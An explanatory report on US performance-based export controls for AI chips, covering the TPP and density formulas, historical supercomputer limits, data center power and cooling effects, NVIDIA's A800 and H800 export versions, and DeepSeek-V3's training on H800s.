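# Export limits on AI chips defined by performance, and their effects on chip design and data centers

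## What the limits measure, and what a chip needs from a building

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep the most capable ones out of China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, which now do most of the computation for building and running AI models. The American company NVIDIA dominates the GPU market.

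The controls require an export license for chips whose computing speed, or speed relative to silicon area, reaches a set limit, while slower chips may not need one. Chip makers that want to keep selling to China therefore have a reason to design chips that stay below the limits, and their customers have to power, cool and house those chips. Understanding these effects requires some knowledge of both the formula in the regulation and the electricity supply of the building.

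### From a list entry to a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls. Entry 3A090 on its list of controlled goods covers advanced AI chips and states their performance thresholds. If a chip reaches a threshold, the exporter next checks the destination. The 2023 rule that tightened the 2022 controls requires a license for China and many other countries, some of which BIS added because it feared that chips would pass through them to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

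Exporters can still sell a chip that requires a license if officials approve the application, but the standard for approval depends on where the chip is going and who is buying it. For China, the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial, meaning refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve. For most of the other countries on the list, it set a presumption of approval, except where the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under the stricter standard. For some less powerful chips, the rule also let exporters notify BIS instead of applying for a license, and gave BIS 25 days to object.

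Since January 2026, a chip's performance has also helped determine how the US reviews license applications for exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) adopted case-by-case review for chips below two performance ceilings, including the NVIDIA H200, if the exporter meets a set of conditions. Other chips under 3A090 still face a presumption of denial there in most circumstances, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026).

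### Why BIS controls chips at all

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military reasons for the limits. Advanced chips are used to train advanced AI models, which can help in designing and using weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. BIS also expected such models to speed up military planning and logistics. It was concerned about their use in uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, hypersonic weapon guidance and cyberattacks, as well as in high-tech surveillance. BIS wrote that it had also tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade, so it wanted a threshold high enough to leave ordinary electronics unrestricted.

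In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the standard argument for controlling chips rather than AI models. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments can also measure computing power, and large AI projects are hard to hide because they fill data centers and use a lot of electricity. They also warned that chip controls do not reach some specialized military AI because it needs little computing power, a limitation that bears directly on BIS's aims.

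### Total processing performance

The main number in 3A090 is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In one such step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. AI models consist largely of enormous quantities of these steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ, the longer one counts.

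NVIDIA's H100, a data center chip of the generation the company introduced in 2022, makes a good worked example. On its product page NVIDIA gives a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. As the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains, it marks a speed "with sparsity", and the speed without sparsity is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut for data in which at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. BIS ignores the shortcut and counts only dense operations, which include the zeros. That leaves about 989 trillion operations per second, and

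989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,830.

The H100 can also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for AI. It then performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is again about 15,830. The values match because halving the bit length doubles the chip's speed, which leaves TPP unchanged. If the formula left out bit length, a maker could double or halve a chip's score by choosing which number format to quote. But at 64 bits, the precision that many scientific simulations use, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a value of only 4,288. BIS takes the highest value over all bit lengths, so the H100's TPP is 15,830.

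A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the 2023 entry, whatever its other properties. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. This makes the limits easier to enforce, because an exporter or a customs lawyer can work out a chip's status from a brochure, without running tests. Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several ways of calculating speed, and BIS rewrote the notes in response. However, TPP overstates the speed a chip achieves in use, by an amount that depends on the job and on parts of the chip that the formula leaves out.

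### Density, memory and links

A buyer who cannot get one fast chip might buy several slow ones. To block that, BIS added a second number in 2023:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimeters, includes only logic dies, not memory, and only those made by processes that use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. NVIDIA's H100 white paper gives a die area of 814 square millimeters, so the chip's performance density is 15,830 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the 2023 entry combines the two numbers in the following thresholds.

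| TPP | Performance density | Position under the 2023 entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a (strictest) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a (strictest) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| under 1,600 | any | outside 3A090 |

The combinations missing from the table also fall outside the entry. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside it if its density is below 3.2, which takes a die of about 750 square millimeters, nearly the size of the H100's die for less than a sixth of its TPP. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need a die larger than about 3,000 square millimeters. For a given TPP, then, more silicon makes a chip easier to export, whereas designers ordinarily try hard to use less silicon because it costs money.

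For many jobs, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, matters as much as arithmetic. A processor die has room for only a little data, so the rest is kept in separate memory chips. Most leading AI products use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in one package. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3,350 gigabytes per second. BIS left memory bandwidth out of its 2023 thresholds but added it in January 2026 under the name "total DRAM bandwidth". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* defines this as the combined bandwidth between the chip and its dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary working memory of computers. The ceilings for case-by-case review are a TPP of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H100 is below both.

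Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips and devices. The H100's NVLink connection to other GPUs carries 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Its PCI Express connection, the general-purpose type that most computer parts use, carries 128. BIS included interconnect bandwidth in the thresholds of the 2022 entry and removed it a year later.

### Training, prefill and decoding

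Which of these properties a user misses most depends on what the chips are used for. To build, or train, a model, chips process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Running the finished model has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. In decoding, it then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

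The H100's figures show why the stages differ. The chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, or roughly 295 operations per byte. A job that needs more operations per byte than this keeps the processor busy, while one that needs fewer leaves it idle at times while data is read from memory.

A model with 30 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 60 gigabytes. When decoding for one user, the chip has to read all the weights to produce each token, which takes about 18 milliseconds at 3,350 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic, two operations per weight, would take about 0.06 milliseconds at full speed. The processor is therefore idle nearly all the time, and a faster one would not raise the user's maximum of about 56 tokens per second. In prefill, the chip can process the prompt's tokens together, so with a 2,000-token prompt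 it can use each weight 2,000 times after fetching it once. The arithmetic then takes about 120 milliseconds, while reading the weights still takes only 18. Arithmetic speed therefore usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decoding.

Companies that serve many customers reduce the problem by generating many answers at once, so that the chip can use each reading of the weights for all of them. But the chip must also read separate intermediate results for each conversation, and these become large in long conversations, so memory bandwidth is still usually the bottleneck. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as the H20 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, can therefore work well for answering questions even though it is poorly suited to training.

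Training resembles prefill in that the chip applies each weight to many tokens at once, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic. But no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. According to NVIDIA, training an earlier language model, Megatron-Turing NLG, took 2,048 chips eight weeks. Chips that share a job must keep exchanging results, and a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting for data from the others. Low interconnect bandwidth can therefore slow training even when every chip is fast at arithmetic.

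TPP suits the purpose BIS gave for it in 2023, because the agency wrote mostly about training large models, and arithmetic is central to training. TPP is a much poorer guide to how well a chip decodes, and the mismatch has been growing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s through 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They found that dense 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow about elevenfold in five years, and memory size and bandwidth not quite threefold. If a chip has that much spare arithmetic capacity, a designer can remove a good part of it before decoding slows down.

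### Following the watts

A chip turns practically all the electricity it uses into heat. Chip makers specify a thermal design power, which is the sustained heat, in watts, that the cooling must be able to remove. Engineers also use it as a convenient measure of power consumption, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do. The fastest version of the H100 has a thermal design power of up to 700 watts, comparable to the output of a small electric heater.

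An AI chip runs in a server whose other parts also use power. NVIDIA's own server, the DGX H100, holds eight H100 chips with a combined rating of 5.6 kilowatts, but NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives the whole server a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. The general-purpose processors, memory, network cards, fans and power-supply losses account for the remaining 4.6 kilowatts. Operators cannot count on average power use being much lower, since according to the same guide these servers run at or near their peak continuously when they do AI work.

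A building's cooling limits how many servers each rack can hold. NVIDIA recommends four of these servers per rack, for a load of 40.8 kilowatts. Air cooling, in which fans blow cool air through the machines, needs at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt, so a full rack needs about 180 cubic meters per minute. Many rooms cannot supply that much. The operator can then put only one or two servers in each rack, so a group of 32 servers takes up 32 or 16 racks instead of 8. The power bill for the servers stays the same, but the racks need more floor space. Spreading out the racks also requires longer cables between them, which can slow the network. NVIDIA's standard layout limits cables in the main network to 50 meters.

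Liquid cooling lets servers stand closer together than air cooling does, because liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air. Pumps push water or another coolant through metal plates on the hottest parts. The server maker Supermicro (2025) fits 32 eight-GPU servers into eight racks with air cooling and into four with liquid. Liquid cooling also requires pipes, pumps and heat exchangers in the building, which an older data center may not have.

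Cooling equipment, transformers and backup power supplies also use electricity. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A value of 1.0 would mean no overhead. An exam study guide, *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, gives a range of 1.3 to 1.5 for air-cooled facilities and a target below 1.2 for AI data centers with direct liquid cooling. These figures are rough because actual values vary with climate and design.

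Suppose a hall has a supply of 1 megawatt, or 1,000 kilowatts, and a PUE of 1.4. About 714 kilowatts reach the computing equipment. In a large installation of the kind NVIDIA describes, network switches, storage and management machines take about a tenth of that, which leaves about 643 kilowatts for the GPU servers. That is enough for 63 servers with 504 chips. They need 16 racks if the room can cool four servers per rack, and 63 if it can cool only one. Each 700-watt chip takes almost 2 kilowatts of the hall's supply. With liquid cooling and a PUE of 1.2, the same megawatt would run 73 servers with 584 chips, which would need 10 racks at eight servers per rack.

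None of this appears in TPP. The formula has no term for watts, heat or floor space, and performance density counts the area of the silicon, which says little about the area of the room. Chips with similar scores can therefore place very different demands on a building. NVIDIA sells a second version of the H100, the H100 NVL, with a TPP of about 13,370 and a maximum rating of 400 watts. On paper it offers 84 percent of the faster version's TPP for 57 percent of the power. (Both speeds are theoretical peaks, and a chip on a tight power budget may not sustain its peak for long.)

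An export limit could leave a buyer needing more power for the same amount of arithmetic. Suppose a chip draws as much power as the fast H100 but has a TPP of 4,790, just under the highest threshold. The 1-megawatt hall would still hold 504 chips but deliver less than a third of the arithmetic. Matching the original would take about 3.3 megawatts, plus the extra cooling and floor space. That is close to a worst case, because a slower chip normally draws less power. How much less depends on how its maker slows it down. Running the whole chip at a lower clock speed and voltage saves a good deal of energy per operation, whereas switching off some of the arithmetic units leaves the memory and links drawing as much power as before. Both methods can bring a chip to the same TPP, so a limit on the combined TPP of all the chips in a data center wouldn't account for the difference in power use either.

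## Limits on supercomputers, from weighted speed to speed per room

In a supercomputer, thousands of processors work together on one problem. Weapons designers use them to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, so the United States limited supercomputer exports by calculated speed decades before it did the same for AI chips.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

From 1991 to 2006, exporters rated computers with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which gave a speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Intel 386, a personal computer processor of the 1980s, had a CTP of about 6 MTOPS.

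Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000. For sales to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, exporters needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 and above 28,000 in August 2000. The threshold later rose to 85,000, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase to 190,000, 27 times the 1996 level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify such changes.

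Raising the limits did not address clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a job over a network. In 2000, GAO had called the controls ineffective because of clusters. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a vendor's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Advisers to the Commerce Department looked at three other measures of speed, but none solved the problem.

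### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using CTP in April 2006 and explained why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed quickly for video and sound, so it overstated their speed on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also rated large groups of ordinary processors too high compared with vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were more valuable for national security work.

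The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. For each processor, the exporter calculates

R = 64-bit operations per cycle × clock rate,

and then adds up the weighted results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other processor. BIS based the weights on the share of peak speed that each type reached in practice, and called 0.3 a rough approximation. The unit of weighted speed is the weighted teraflops (WT), or one trillion weighted operations per second.

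The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates APP for several machines of the time, including the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built from AMD's Opteron processors. Each Opteron performed 2 operations per cycle at 2.6 billion cycles per second, which is 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a machine with 1,024 Opterons had an APP of about 1.6. An XT3 exceeded the new limit of 0.75 with 481 processors, while the Cray X1E, a vector machine, did so with only 47.

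Exporters could work out APP from sales literature, but the formula barely restricted clusters. Under the guide, a cluster that used a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand had the APP of its fastest single server, however many servers it contained. A buyer could put 1,024 Opterons as fast as the XT3's into 256 four-processor servers and connect them by Ethernet, and the cluster's official APP would be 0.00624. The XT3's APP was 256 times as high because it used a network that Cray had designed for it.

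BIS made this choice knowingly, citing the Chinese clusters then on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, as evidence that China could already get that much computing power. It wanted to concentrate on specialized machines that it could still control. Officials had also considered including memory or interconnect bandwidth in the formula, but found such measures hard to define or dependent on manufacturers' confidential data. Twenty years later, BIS adopted a limit on memory bandwidth for AI chips.

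Like the old limits, the new one became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it after Wassenaar's 2009 meeting, again in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), and then in the corresponding rules for both the 2013 and 2015 plenary agreements. APP was also of little use for controlling AI hardware, because a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, even if it is very fast at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI models use and that TPP includes.

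### One hundred petaflops in a room

In October 2022, along with its first limits on AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a definition of a supercomputer that adds up the performance of the processors in a cluster. The definition also refers to physical space, which is rare in export controls. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). One petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second.

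BIS illustrated the volume with racks 6.5 feet tall, each taking up 4 by 4 feet, on 6,400 square feet of floor. That makes 400 racks in a square 80 feet (24 meters) on a side. The volume may include adjacent floors of the building and empty space between racks.

Under the 2022 rule, anyone who knew that a covered item would help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China that met the definition needed a license. BIS would presume denial for most buyers, and no license exceptions applied. Advanced AI chips already needed a license for China, so the rule most affected ordinary parts that exporters could otherwise sell freely. BIS expected the rule to produce only five additional license applications a year.

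It takes only 1,493 H100 AI chips to reach 100 petaflops, at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second each. They fit into 187 of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, which together draw at most 1.9 megawatts. At four servers per rack, they fill 47 racks, less than an eighth of the 400 in BIS's example. A Fujitsu system with NVIDIA's related Grace Hopper processors needs a similar amount of power for its speed. Its TOP500 entry lists a peak of 72.8 petaflops and a power draw of 983 kilowatts, or about 1.35 megawatts per 100 petaflops.

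Ordinary server processors need far more room and electricity. Supermicro's *High Performance Computing Rack-Scale Building Blocks* (2026) describes a block of 20 air-cooled servers with 1,280 AMD processor cores. The cores run at 3.55 billion cycles per second, and the block draws an estimated 33 kilowatts. At 32 operations per cycle for each core, the block peaks at about 0.145 petaflops. Reaching 100 petaflops would take 688 blocks and almost 23 megawatts.

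If an operator spread this equipment evenly over 400 rack positions, the H100 servers would produce less than 5 kilowatts of heat per position, which many older rooms can remove with air cooling. The ordinary servers would produce about 57 kilowatts, close to the 60-kilowatt maximum that the server maker HPE gives for its rear-door cooler, a liquid-cooled panel on the back of a rack. With one block per rack, 400 racks of ordinary servers would reach only 58 petaflops and stay below the limit.

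Filling all 400 positions with H100 racks would give 12,800 chips and about 860 petaflops, more than eight times the threshold. The servers would need 16.3 megawatts. Cooling them with air alone would require fans to move about 72,000 cubic meters of air per minute, roughly the volume of BIS's envelope every second. An operator would probably choose liquid cooling or leave more space between racks.

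### Spreading the machine out

Spacing the servers farther apart can also take a machine outside the definition, at least on a literal reading. A system with a peak of exactly 100 petaflops falls outside it if the system occupies slightly more than 41,600 cubic feet. With H100 servers, that is a little over 6 cubic meters per server, including the space between servers. A larger system falls outside the definition if no 41,600-cubic-foot section of it reaches 100 petaflops.

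The following table shows the signal delay for three machines, assuming that the equipment stands on one square floor, that only the 6.5-foot height of the racks counts, and that all cables run parallel to the walls to a switch in the middle. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a meter of optical fiber.

| Peak speed at 64 bits | Space needed to escape | Side of the square | Longest cable to the middle | Delay from corner to corner |
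|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 petaflops | 1,180 m³ | 24 m | 24 m | 0.24 microseconds |
| 1,000 petaflops | 11,800 m³ | 77 m | 77 m | 0.77 microseconds |
| 2,736 petaflops | 32,200 m³ | 128 m | 128 m | 1.28 microseconds |

A machine near the threshold would therefore lose almost nothing by spreading out. At 1,000 petaflops, an H100 system packed four servers to a rack would fit in a square about 26 meters on a side. Spreading it out would require almost nine times the floor area, and its longest cables would exceed the 50 meters NVIDIA allows in its standard layout.

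The extra delay, about half a microsecond, matters less for AI training than for simulations that keep exchanging tiny messages. Chips in training exchange large blocks of data, and sending 100 megabytes over a 400-gigabit link takes about 2,000 microseconds. The volume limit is thus easiest to escape for AI training, which BIS has since made the main target of its chip controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might not accept the literal reading. One commenter asked what BIS meant by "closely coupled" processor cores in its description of a typical supercomputer. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that it meant thousands of cores working in parallel in the same location over a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, the same networks that had kept clusters out of the APP calculation. It added that computers connected over long distances through the internet would not qualify.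 Two halls on one campus fall between these cases, and the reply doesn't settle how to measure them.

### The complaint that the limit is easy to reach

Another commenter told BIS that reaching the supercomputer threshold was "not difficult" and that the rule could then block even a standard laptop if somebody used it in the machine. The commenter was right that the threshold is easy to reach, since 187 servers are enough. The commenter also wanted BIS to name the items it was actually concerned about. BIS denied that it had been unclear and pointed to the numbers in the definition and the military concerns it had described in 2022. It did not address how easily a data center could reach those numbers.

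The commenter also objected that a Chinese operator could buy parts for a computer below the limit and later quietly upgrade it with equipment from another supplier. A signed statement about the computer's size that was accurate at the time of sale might then be false a year later. The commenter argued that exporters would need such statements for every Chinese computer installation, whatever its size, and asked for a published list of known supercomputers instead.

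BIS answered that it would keep adding supercomputer organizations to its Entity List, which names foreign buyers that face extra license requirements. It expected exporters to consider information that reached them in the normal course of business and to investigate when that information gave them reason to, but not to obtain statements from every computer user in China. This makes the rule less burdensome, but enforcement then depends on what a seller happens to know about a customer's building.

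### LineShine

The Chinese supercomputer LineShine took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it reached 2,198 petaflops in the ranking's 64-bit test, out of a theoretical peak of 2,736. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) listed it with 13,789,440 cores. At 304 cores per LX2 processor, that is 45,360 processors.

The LX2 is a custom Chinese general-purpose processor, and LineShine has no separate accelerators such as GPUs. Even so, each LX2 has a peak of about 60 trillion 64-bit operations per second, close to the H100's 67 trillion. It would take 1,658 of them to reach the 100-petaflops threshold. Under the 2006 formula, a single LX2 would have an APP of at least 18, or 24 times the limit BIS then set for an entire computer.

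LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts, or roughly 930 watts per processor, including each processor's share of the other equipment. It performs 52 billion operations per second per watt in the 64-bit test, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan, the American machine in second place. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would need about 36 megawatts.

LineShine's peak is 27 times the threshold in BIS's definition. To stay outside the definition, its builders would have had to spread the machine over the 32,200 cubic meters in the last row of the table. But the definition restricts what suppliers under US jurisdiction may sell, and LineShine's processors and network are Chinese designs. BIS put the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, where the machine stands, on the Entity List in 2021, and in 2022 extended the restrictions on the center to more goods made abroad with American technology.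 According to Shenzhen Government Online (2026), the machine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs both that center and the one in Guangzhou, which BIS listed in 2015.

So the controls did not keep China from building the fastest machine on the list, although they may have delayed it or made it more expensive. LineShine is also weaker evidence about AI than about simulation. In a TOP500 test that allows less precise numbers for much of the work, it reached 7,920 petaflops, while El Capitan reached 16,700. TOP500 attributed LineShine's modest result to its lack of accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) likewise thought the ranking might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its position in AI.

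## Chips with slower links: the A800 and H800 under the 2022 rule

The first US limit on AI chips took effect on October 21, 2022. It required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling versions of its best chips that had slower links but were otherwise nearly unchanged. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading language model on these versions.

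### Two conditions joined by "and"

The 2022 version of entry 3A090 covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. A chip reached this score, the forerunner of total processing performance (TPP), with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The second threshold was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to its working memory. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left those out, the rule did not limit memory speed. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a maker could not avoid it by slowing a chip's connections with a software setting that the buyer could undo.

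In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told exporters that the United States now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. But BIS had also drawn the rule narrowly, to cover only the most advanced chips then in existence and to minimize disruption to trade.

Requiring a chip to meet both conditions helped keep the rule narrow. Training a large model depends on fast links, while a chip for games or a single workstation does not need them. Kendler did not state this reasoning, but a test that requires both properties singles out the chips that companies put in large clusters. It also lets a chipmaker avoid the limits with a chip that fails either condition.

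The thresholds closely match the specifications of NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection carries exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By this count, NVIDIA could have exempted the A100 by cutting its arithmetic speed about 4 percent, without slowing its links. The H100, with a score of 15,830, would have needed a 70 percent cut. Slowing the links was enough to exempt either chip.

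### What NVIDIA changed

NVIDIA introduced the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in 2023. The table compares the 80-gigabyte versions for large servers, using NVIDIA's specifications.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,830 | 15,830 |
| 64-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 19.5 | 19.5 | 67 | 1 |
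| NVLink (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| PCI Express (gigabytes per second) | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 2,039 | 2,039 | 3,350 | 3,350 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 400 | 700 | 700 |

With PCI Express included, the A800's links add up to 464 gigabytes per second and the H800's to 528, so both stay under 600.

The chip entry gave NVIDIA no reason to cut the H800's 64-bit speed. Engineers at DeepSeek, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put that cut down to regulation too, without naming the rule. The older limits on whole computers may be the explanation. Even at the lower weight of 0.3, eight H100s have an Adjusted Peak Performance of about 161 weighted teraflops. A comment that the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in 2023 gave the limit as 29, soon to be 70. Eight H800s come to 2.4. The cut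 also makes it harder to reach the supercomputer definition's 100 petaflops at 64 bits, which would take 1,493 H100s but about 100,000 H800s. (The definition's alternative test, 200 petaflops at 32 bits, would still catch about 3,000 H800s.)

The export versions made almost no difference to the data center building. If moving one bit takes 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an assumed round figure, carrying 500 gigabytes less per second over the slower links saves 20 watts, or 3 percent of the H800's 700-watt rating. NVIDIA kept that rating the same as the H100's. A hall with a 1-megawatt supply that can run 504 H100s can therefore run 504 H800s, in the same racks and with the same cooling. Their combined rated arithmetic speed is also the same.

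The fixed limit on link speed became more restrictive as chips got faster. An A100 can perform 520 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink, and an A800 can perform 780. The figure is about 1,100 for the H100 and almost 2,500 for the H800. The H800 is more than three times as fast as the A800 at arithmetic but has the same NVLink speed, so a job that kept the A800 busy could leave the H800 idle while data moved between chips.

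### Biren's chip

The rule also affected chips that Chinese companies designed, because most of them depended on foreign factories. A company headquartered in China needed a license to send the design of a controlled chip abroad for production if it had created the design with certain American software. BIS wrote that such chips had gone to the Chinese military. As Kendler told exporters, the controls also covered foreign-made chips that met the limits.

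Biren, a Shanghai company, had designed the BR100, a data center chip, and relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it. Biren had announced a speed of 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 16,384, slightly higher than the H100's. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that TSMC had suspended production for Biren while it dealt with the new rule. The *Financial Times* reported the following month that Biren had lowered the chip's transfer rate. The figure on Biren's website had dropped from 640 gigabytes per second to 576.

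A 10 percent cut in link speed was thus enough to bring a chip below the limit, even if its arithmetic performance was more than three times the threshold, and would have had very little effect on the chip's usefulness. BIS ended this workaround in October 2023 by putting Biren on the Entity List, after which link speed mattered much less.

### What slower links do to training

Engineers can divide training among chips in several ways, and these put different loads on the links between chips. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and the groups combine their corrections to the weights at the end of each step. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. Both methods can usually run over the ordinary network between servers.

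Tensor parallelism puts more load on the links. It splits the multiplications within a layer among several chips, usually the eight in one server. Each chip has only part of the answer, so the chips must add their parts together before they can go on. They do this twice per layer when the model processes text and twice more when training works backward through the layers to correct the weights.

Suppose eight chips share a layer with 805 million weights and process 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers of 16 bits. At peak speed, the arithmetic takes 0.83 milliseconds. In a common method, each chip sends about 117 megabytes for each of the two additions. The H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second in one direction, so its two additions take 0.52 milliseconds. The H800 can send only 200 gigabytes per second, so its additions take 1.17 milliseconds.

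If computation and communication don't overlap, the layer takes 1.36 milliseconds on H100s and 2.01 on H800s, or 48 percent longer, and the H800s spend more than half of that time waiting for data. In practice, chips compute more slowly than their peak speed, so the slower links make less difference. At half the peak speed, the layer would take 30 percent longer on H800s than on H100s.

A buyer must either accept that delay and run the servers for longer, or buy more chips, each of which needs a power supply, cooling and rack space. Chips draw less power while waiting for data, but they still draw a considerable amount. A limit on links can therefore increase the electricity a training run needs without changing any chip's power rating.

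A job that fits on one chip does not use NVLink, so the H800's slower links do not affect it. Memory bandwidth, which usually limits decoding speed, is the same in the H800 and the H100. The 2022 limit also did not apply to the network between servers. NVIDIA's InfiniBand cards carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second in each direction, and a server can have one for every chip. An H800 with such a card can exchange data with other servers as fast as an H100 with the same card.

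### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes how the language model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers. If each server drew as much power as NVIDIA's DGX H100, together they would have needed up to 2.6 megawatts. At four servers per rack, they would have filled 64 racks.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token.

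This reduces arithmetic but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 selectable experts of each such layer over 64 chips in eight servers, and the model uses eight of them for each token. The token's intermediate results have to travel to the chips that hold those experts, and the experts' outputs have to travel back. Moving the data would have taken about as long as the computation, so without further measures the chips would have been idle about half the time.

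DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth, according to Zhao and colleagues. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold larger pieces of the model, so DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. It recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and moved a running average of the weights to the servers' ordinary memory. It divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages.

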